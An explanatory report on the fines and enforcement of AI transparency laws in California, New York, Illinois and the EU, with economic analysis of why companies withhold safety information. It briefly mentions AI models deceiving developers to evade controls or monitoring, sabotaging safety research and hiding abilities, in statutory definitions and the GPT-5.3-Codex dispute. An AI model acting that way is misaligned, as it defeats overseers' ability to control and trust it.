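# Penalties for breaking AI transparency duties

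## AI transparency duties and what a breach costs

AI transparency duties legally require developers of the most capable AI models to publish information about those models or report it to an authority. Until 2025, most such disclosure was voluntary. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published documents on how they test for dangerous capabilities and issued a "system card" or "model card" with each new model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written much of that practice into law, with fines for violations.

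The American laws address rare and very large harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

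The case for compelling disclosure starts from the claim that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) takes this argument from an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The group cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a warning of what happens when companies keep such findings to themselves.

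SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, but it sets no safety standard that their models must meet. A developer that honestly described a modest plan and then followed it would seem to comply. The law also does not make developers pay for harm their models cause. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, ended one message about it with the words "No liability". The law's effect therefore depends almost entirely on whether developers meet their duty to disclose, and so on the penalties for breaking it.

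### Three duties and the ways to break them

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The developer must keep the framework on its website and up to date. It has a separate duty to report on each new model when it releases one. When an incident occurs, it must notify a government office rather than the public.

A company can break any of these duties by disclosing nothing, disclosing late or making false statements, and some breaches are much easier to notice than others. Anyone can check online whether a model has come out without a report, but an incident that the company never reported is invisible to outsiders. A false report poses a different problem because it looks complete, and an enforcer has to show that it does not match what the company knew or did.

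A sanction is any adverse legal consequence of a breach. It is usually a fine, but it can also be an order to suspend a product or a rule that makes the company easier to hold liable for harm. The American state laws rely on civil penalties, which are sums that a party must pay to the state without any criminal conviction. A private right of action is a statutory right for people outside government to sue over a breach. A right to cure lets a company that receives notice of a breach avoid any payment by correcting it within a fixed time.

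### California

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as meeting both tests.

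A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its protection of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Every frontier developer must also publish a short report on or before the release of a new model, covering basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months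 unless they set another reasonable schedule.

For incidents the ordinary deadline is 15 days from discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", and the definition is narrow:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results
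- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The July 2025 draft of California's bill would have made developers report intrusions whether or not anyone was hurt, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An amendment of 5 September added the condition that weight theft must result in injury or death before developers have to report it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that theft matters before any injury because someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. As the law stands, a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence service would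 not have to file an incident report with California until somebody was harmed.

SB 53's penalty clause covers four kinds of conduct by a large frontier developer: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. The last goes beyond disclosure by making a company's published promises enforceable, and disputes over it have already begun. The law excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General may sue to recover it.

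This clause names only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents and publish a basic model report, but they face no civil penalty under the clause if they don't. The text also doesn't define "violation," so a framework that is missing for a year might be one violation or a great many. If it is one violation, the most the company can owe is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

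The flat ceiling replaced a graded scheme. In July 2025, Wiener agreed to three tiers of penalty based on what the company knew and how much danger it created (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bottom tier covered unknowing breaches that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, and gave companies 30 days to fix them after a notice from the Attorney General. The middle tier covered breaches that were either knowing or dangerous, and the top tier covered those that were both. The September amendments removed the tiers and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because penalties were to rise with the tier, the cut presumably reduced them most for the gravest breaches. A company that knowingly conceals a dangerous incident now faces the same maximum as one that publishes a report late, and the court must distinguish them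 by severity. The final law also has no right to cure, even for minor breaches.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that both houses passed in 2025 would have let the Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amending bill cut these figures to $1 million and $3 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The same bill adopted California's $500 million revenue test and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027. The required frameworks and model reports now match California's.

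New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The clock can therefore start before the company has reached a conclusion. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a word that leaves more room for a long internal inquiry. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

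New York also creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers fund the office in proportionate shares. It receives incident reports, may write rules, and can add reporting or publication requirements, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power to extend the duties. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file that identifies its owners and contacts. This rule is worded as a ban, but the penalty for breaking it is small. The office can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of its costs.

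Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Act copies most of California's definitions, including the narrow one of a critical safety incident. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, the same as New York's and considerably shorter than California's (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large frontier developers. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and the penalty for a missing or false one is the same $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty.

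Illinois adds an annual independent audit. From 1 January 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins, each large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company. It must give the auditor the unredacted versions of what it has published. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Failing to obtain an audit is a breach that can lead to the civil penalty. California's bill also included an audit requirement, starting in 2030, until the September amendments deleted it.

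None of the three states lets the public sue for these penalties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York statutes expressly rule out a private right of action, while California's SB 53 has no such general bar but lets only the Attorney General seek civil penalties. California does let employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. SB 53 also leaves existing remedies under other laws intact, so people injured by a model can still bring claims under those laws.

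### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, a wider group than the American laws cover. All of them must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

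The Act does not turn "undue delay" into days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does. Signing it is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Providers that sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework and send it to the AI Office, and to submit a report on each model by the time they place it on the market. For incidents they accept a scale of deadlines for a first report:

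- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Under the Code, signatories must report the theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt. But most of the material they submit goes only to the AI Office. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so Europeans may learn less from the Code than Californians learn from SB 53.

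Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Above that, the maximum rises with turnover, reaching €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, which include giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The fines are for breaching duties in the Act, so departing from the Code is not an offence in itself, but the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. It can also restrict a model's access to the market.

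| Law | Duty | Deadline | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Model report by release; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Attorney General only; employees over retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Model report by release; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General only; express bar on private suits |
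| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in New York, plus an annual audit; framework and audit from 2028 | Model report by release; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Attorney General; emergency management agency for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General only; express bar on private suits |
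| EU, AI Act | Documentation and training summary; for systemic-risk models, risk assessment and incident reports | Incidents "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No private right of action in the Act; companies that build on a model may complain to the AI Office |

### Why the American fines came down

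California's vetoed SB 1047 mainly penalised harm rather than failures to disclose. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalties at that threshold would have been roughly $10 million and $30 million, the same figures that New York's legislators later chose. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected to regulating models by their size and expense, but he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

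A year later Wiener's office took part in the talks that preceded the smaller fine. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics were also involved. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a similar account at the committee hearing of 11 September 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He described the last amendments as a response to "good faith concerns about large developers". It is less clear why the figure became $1 million. When the newspaper asked Wiener's staff why the bill was amended, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer.

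At the hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked how legislators could know that they would not stifle innovation. Wiener called the bill "very light touch" and argued that safety rules protect innovation, because a disaster in an unregulated industry would provoke a much harsher reaction. He said the large developers had already promised to take safety steps and the bill required them to be transparent about those steps. If he is right, the fine needs to have only a modest effect, since most companies would disclose anyway.

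In a joint letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that even the reduced fine of $1 million was too high for what might be a paperwork error. They warned that it would punish developers acting in good faith for technical mistakes and do little to deter real harm. They also asked for at least 60 days to cure a violation, because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The statute partly addresses these concerns, since the fine depends on severity, with a maximum of $1 million, and a developer may amend an incident report when it learns more. The request for a grace period is stronger, because legislators had planned one for harmless lapses two months earlier. But a grace period suits a missing web page much better than an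 unreported incident, where a 60-day delay could defeat the purpose of the report.

Anthropic supported SB 53, and in its letter it mainly argued for having binding duties at all. The company wrote that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If competition does push companies to disclose less, the penalty has to outweigh that pressure, and a small fine may not do so for companies this large. The San Francisco Public Press put the combined market value of the five it named at nearly $5.7 trillion.

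Some advocates of regulation still saw value in a small fine. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilisation, told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies are "very transactional", so even a small fine sends a message, and that without one they would have no reason to comply. Woodside described transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy", a way to learn about harms before writing stricter laws. SB 53 fines a company for failing to disclose or for breaking its own framework, not for deaths, so the newspaper misread the clause when it divided $1 million by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life.

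Morrison Foerster presented New York's amendments as bringing the state closer to California and potentially easing compliance for companies that operate in both. This is a good argument for matching the duties, since a company can then write one framework for several states, but a much weaker one for matching the fines, because a common maximum saves nothing for a company that complies. New York did not follow California on everything, and kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

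By 2026 the lower penalties had become the norm. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously and drew only five votes against in the Senate. The companies accepted a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and the country's first compulsory audits, backed by fines of $1 million and $3 million. They may have considered fines of that size tolerable, or mostly wanted state laws to converge while Congress had passed no federal law.

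## Why companies withhold information and how large a penalty must be

If Wiener is right that the large developers would disclose anyway, the size of the fine hardly matters. Economists have a formal argument for something close to his view. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers reveal everything they know about their products without being legally required to, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this "unravelling".

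Suppose ten sellers offer products of quality 1 through 10, and each can prove its product's quality for free. If all ten stay silent, buyers expect the average quality, 5.5, and pay accordingly. The seller with quality 10 loses by this, so it publishes its proof. The remaining products average 5, which gives the seller with quality 9 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the seller with quality 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product is the worst.

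Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the evidence from markets such as healthcare, education and finance, and found that unravelling often does not occur in practice. If unravelling occurred among AI developers, a developer with a safe model would publish its test results, customers would assume the worst of any developer that didn't, and a fine would add nothing.

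### Where the argument breaks down for AI

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- buyers know that the seller has the information
- buyers can check what the seller tells them
- buyers draw the right conclusion from silence
- the people who react to the information are also the people at risk from the product
- disclosure has no cost of its own, such as helping a competitor

The first assumption is doubtful for AI because outsiders don't know what a developer knows. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops partway if some sellers have no information, because a seller with bad news can stay silent and look like one of them. If a developer publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it may have found a danger or may never have tested for it. Silence about incidents is even harder to interpret, because a company that has had none also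 has nothing to report.

Even when a developer publishes information, it is difficult to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) noted that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot rule out that the answers were in a model's training data.

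People also seem to be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. As expected, players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers get that kind of feedback about a restaurant's hygiene but very little about catastrophic risk, because the events they could learn from are rare.

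The failure of the fourth assumption may matter most. A company that buys an AI coding assistant cares whether the code works. If the same model could help a stranger attack a power grid, most of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A fully informed customer might still choose the model because it is cheap and works well, and would have little reason to pay less for it.

A company may withhold a safety warning because competitors will read it too. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders patch software or tighten filters, which benefits the laboratory because an accident would hurt it as well. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind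 and speed up its own research. The laboratory issues the warning only if its benefit from warning, minus the cost of preparing the report, exceeds the loss from a faster rival multiplied by the chance that the rival speeds up.

In Ding's model, the laboratories with the most advanced research withhold warnings most often, because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up. These are presumably the laboratories whose warnings matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning is worth $10 million to a laboratory, costs $2 million to prepare, and has a 20% chance of making the rival speed up. A laboratory with a small lead, which would lose $5 million to a faster rival, has an expected loss of $1 million from that risk, so it issues the warning. A laboratory with a large lead, which would lose $50 million, has an expected loss of $10 million, so it keeps quiet.

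The model is a simplification, and Ding acknowledges that we cannot tell from public records whether any real warning changed a rival's plans. But there is evidence in those records that developers react to news of each other's progress. For example, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

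### What developers disclosed voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the researchers changed their criteria for the first time in 2025, and they also scored some companies for the first time that year. Still, some companies withdrew information they had once published. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its main model, but in 2025 it did not.

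The earlier rise also has an explanation largely unrelated to market pressure. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and each company released new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. Companies evidently held a good deal of information that they were willing to publish when asked.

The 2025 scores ran from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. This gap suggests that buyers do little to punish silence, since otherwise the least open companies would have to catch up or lose business. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Buyers' pressure to disclose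 may work a little better there, since a corporate buyer can ask questions before signing a contract.

The index covers much more than safety, so companies' explicit safety promises are a closer test. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

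The scores measure whether a company showed that it had kept its commitments, and on average these companies did so for about half of them. A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may have good security and prefer not to describe it, and some of the 16 hardly develop models at all. The government had also set up no way to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them.

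At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty had still not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept them. Reputation alone got most of these companies to publish something, but it did much less to make them publish anything that outsiders could use against them.

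### What a penalty has to outweigh

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way to work out how large a legal penalty must be. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968) he treated breaking the law as a decision that people make by comparing what they would gain with what they can expect to lose. A company that cares only about money will meet a disclosure duty when

p × F > G

where *p* is the chance that it pays a penalty for staying silent, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what it gains from silence. The left side is the expected penalty. It follows that *F* must be larger than *G* divided by *p*, so if companies pay for only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain.

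The table applies this to California's maximum penalty for a single violation and the EU's fine of 3% of revenue, for two sizes of company. It assumes a 10% chance that the company pays.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Expected penalty at a 10% chance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fine of 3% of revenue | $15 million | $600 million |
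| Expected penalty at a 10% chance | $1.5 million | $60 million |

Whether $100,000 is enough depends on what the company is hiding. If it has neglected to write a model report that would take $50,000 of staff time, the expected penalty is twice what it saves. But if reporting an incident would delay by one month a product that earns $200 million a year in profit, hiding the incident is worth about $17 million. A $1 million fine would then be far too small even if the company were certain to pay it. With a 10% chance of having to pay, the 3% fine would deter the larger company, because the expected penalty of $60 million exceeds $17 million. It would not deter the smaller company, because even the full fine is only $15 million.

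The 10% chance of paying a penalty is an assumption, and the real chance must vary a great deal between breaches. Somebody has to notice the breach, an authority has to decide to act, and it then has to win. If each step has a 50% chance, the company pays one time in eight. Somebody is almost certain to notice a missing framework, but might be very unlikely to notice an incident that only a few employees know about. If the overall chance fell to 2%, the penalty needed to outweigh a $17 million gain would be about $830 million, which is more than 3% of revenue even for the $20 billion company.

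### Counting violations

Because SB 53 doesn't define "violation", the number of violations could matter far more than the maximum penalty for each one. The wording of the penalty clause suggests that each missing document counts as at least one violation. A court might also count each day of delay as a violation. The table shows what a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe under each reading, again assuming a 10% chance that it has to pay.

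| Breach and method of counting | Maximum fine | Expected penalty | Maximum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework missing for a year, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | 0.005% |
| Framework and five model reports missing, one violation each | $6 million | $600,000 | 0.03% |
| Framework missing for a year, one violation a day | $365 million | $36.5 million | 1.8% |

Counting by the day would raise California's maximum to more than half of the EU's maximum for the same company. It would also be very harsh on the smallest covered companies, since $365 million is 73% of the annual revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. A court would probably not impose that much for a late document, because the statute ties the amount to the severity of the violation. But a company's lawyers cannot be sure of that, and the uncertainty alone may deter some breaches.

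Daily counting also gives a company that has missed a deadline a reason to publish today rather than next month, because each day of delay adds to the penalty. If a missing document is a single violation however long it stays missing, further delay adds nothing. But daily counting can have the opposite effect when a company has hidden an incident. After 200 days of silence, coming forward would mean admitting to violations that carry up to $200 million in penalties, and the company might reasonably prefer to keep quiet unless the law reduced penalties for companies that confess.

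### Larger fines or more frequent ones

In Becker's formula, a $100 million fine with a 1% chance of payment has the same expected value as a $2 million fine with a 50% chance. But a company may be unable to pay the larger fine, and the evidence suggests that the more certain one deters better. Both are reasons for governments not to save money on investigators by writing very large fines into law.

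Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. In his model, this is true only of offenders who enjoy risk, and a cautious company should fear the large, unlikely fine more than the small, likely one. Later research has mostly supported the belief that Becker noted. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does.

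Most of that research concerns individuals and ordinary crime, and companies with legal departments may calculate more carefully. One study of companies, published by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward in 2005, found that after an American state fined a pulp or paper mill for water pollution, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

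Ding gives a different reason for caution about very large penalties. In the model, a fine for silence has the same effect on the laboratory's choice as a reward for reporting with the same expected value. Either one adds to what the laboratory already gains when defenders act on its warning. Over a range of values, doubling this total benefit doubles the number of warnings, but it also doubles the chance that each warning leads the rival to speed up, so warnings lead the rival to speed up four times as often. The reward that minimises accident risk is zero if the laboratory has enough to lose from an accident, and positive but limited if it has little to lose.

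This is a serious objection to heavy penalties for withholding public warnings, at least if rivals behave as the model assumes. The objection is weaker for penalties for failing to report incidents, because those reports go to government offices and rivals need not learn of them. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a public warning makes the rival speed up.

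### Two British laws without fines

Gender pay gap reporting in Britain suggests that disclosure duties do not always need large fines. Organisations with 250 or more employees must publish annual figures comparing men's and women's pay. The deadline is 30 March for most public authorities and 4 April for everyone else, according to the official guidance, *Report your gender pay gap data* (2026). In 2018, the first year of reporting, the government announced that every employer it had identified as covered by the law had published its data, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *100% of UK employers publish gender pay gap data*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, announced full reporting again for 2023–24 and 2024–25.

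The EHRC achieved this without fining anyone for missing the 2023, 2024 or 2025 deadlines. Enforcement records that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) obtained through a freedom of information request show that the regulator sent 1,886 warning notices for failure to report, but opened no investigations and obtained no court orders. Lewis Silkin argues that the EHRC may not even have the power to enforce the duty, because the regulations that created the duty do not explicitly grant that power. By Becker's formula, employers who considered only the fine would have had no reason to report.

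The regulator's approach was cheap and quick. In 2018 it planned to write within days to every employer that had missed the deadline, giving each 28 days to comply before it began an investigation, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *EHRC sets out enforcement strategy for failure to comply with gender pay gap reporting*. It has also named employers that did not report. Personnel Today reported that the defence company Ultra Electronics was among those named for 2023–24. For a large employer with a reputation to protect, a letter followed by bad publicity may be worse than the few days of payroll work that the report requires.

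The claim of full compliance needs qualification. EHRC (2024) stated that only six organisations had missed that year's deadline, and EHRC's *Update on gender pay gap reporting for 2024-25* gives ten for the following year. But the regulator sent 609 warning notices in 2024 and 625 in 2025. The smaller numbers probably count only the employers that still had not reported months later, after most of the others had received a notice and reported. About 11,000 employers report, so between 5% and 6% received a notice each year, and that share barely changed from 2023 to 2025. The notices seem to get late employers to report, but to do little to deter lateness.

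Even when every employer reports, some of the figures may be wrong. The EHRC questioned the accuracy of 30 employers' figures in 2024 and 42 employers' in 2025, well under 1% of the total. It looks for signs of error, such as large swings from one year to the next or a median pay gap that is mathematically impossible given the other figures, so an employer that invented plausible numbers would have a good chance of escaping notice.

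The UK Modern Slavery Act of 2015 had a much worse record. Section 54 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their businesses and supply chains. *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021), by the campaign group Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, assessed more than 16,000 statements over five years and reported that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply. Many of the published statements were too general to describe the risks in a particular industry or region.

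Those companies could have complied with very little effort. As Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* explains, the Act sets no deadline for publication and only lists topics that a statement "may" cover, so a company can lawfully leave them all out. A company can even comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The only way to enforce the duty is for a government minister to ask a court for an injunction, and no minister ever has. The government attributed this to the cost and to the difficulty of assessing compliance, according to the law firm Linklaters.

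Neither the pay-reporting law nor the slavery-statement law ever led to a fine, so fines cannot explain why nearly all employers complied with the first and 40% of companies ignored the second. Companies also had little to gain from withholding a slavery statement, because it had to contain so little. A more likely explanation is that missing pay reports are easy to spot. Every employer owes the same figures by a fixed date, and a regulator contacts those that don't report. The comparison is imperfect, since the 40% figure dates from 2021 and the laws cover different organisations. Employees also have a personal interest in their employer's pay figures that few customers have in its supply chain.

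Parliament is considering a bill that would make companies' slavery statements easier to check and add a fine. Statements would have to cover six subjects or explain any omissions, and companies would have to publish them within six months of the end of the financial year. The maximum penalty would be £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. Benson, Good and colleagues (2026) note in *Proposed Amendments to the UK Modern Slavery Act* that the government could impose only one penalty per statement per year. That limit would settle how violations are counted, a question California left open. The bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

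Frontier model reports have much in common with pay reports. A model's release is public and the report is due by the same day, so an official with a list of releases could write to any developer whose report was missing. A fine of $1 million might well be enough for this duty, provided that officials do send these letters. They can't do the same for a hidden incident, and because it is unlikely to be discovered, the penalty for hiding it must be much larger unless the authorities can make discovery more likely.

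## What counts as a breach

A regulator can write to a developer about a missing model report only if it knows that the developer owed one. In Becker's formula, the chance of establishing this is part of *p*, the chance that the developer pays the fine. If nobody can establish that a developer has broken its duty, *p* is zero, and a fine of 3% of turnover deters no more than a fine of $1 million.

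The question of what counts as a breach came up twice in the first year of California's law. In February 2026, a watchdog group and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do. In August, a state official said OpenAI did not have to report a cyberattack by its own models.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, so the company writes the rule that the Attorney General must later enforce. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities at levels such as "High" and "Critical" and attaches safeguards to them. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level,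 but it had passed all three tests that serve as warning signs.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special protection at this level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not followed the framework, saying the company did not appear to have put this protection in place before the release.

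OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

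Even if OpenAI's reading is right, an outsider would struggle to check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure it, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The published evidence is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when Irregular, a security company, separately tested the model on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. An improved model can also remain below the level that triggers the safeguards, and nobody can say how far below without an agreed measure.

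Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to comply with the framework, so an honest misreading would not be a complete defence for OpenAI. If the clarification materially changed the framework rather than explaining it, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification.

No official publicly answered either question at the time. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

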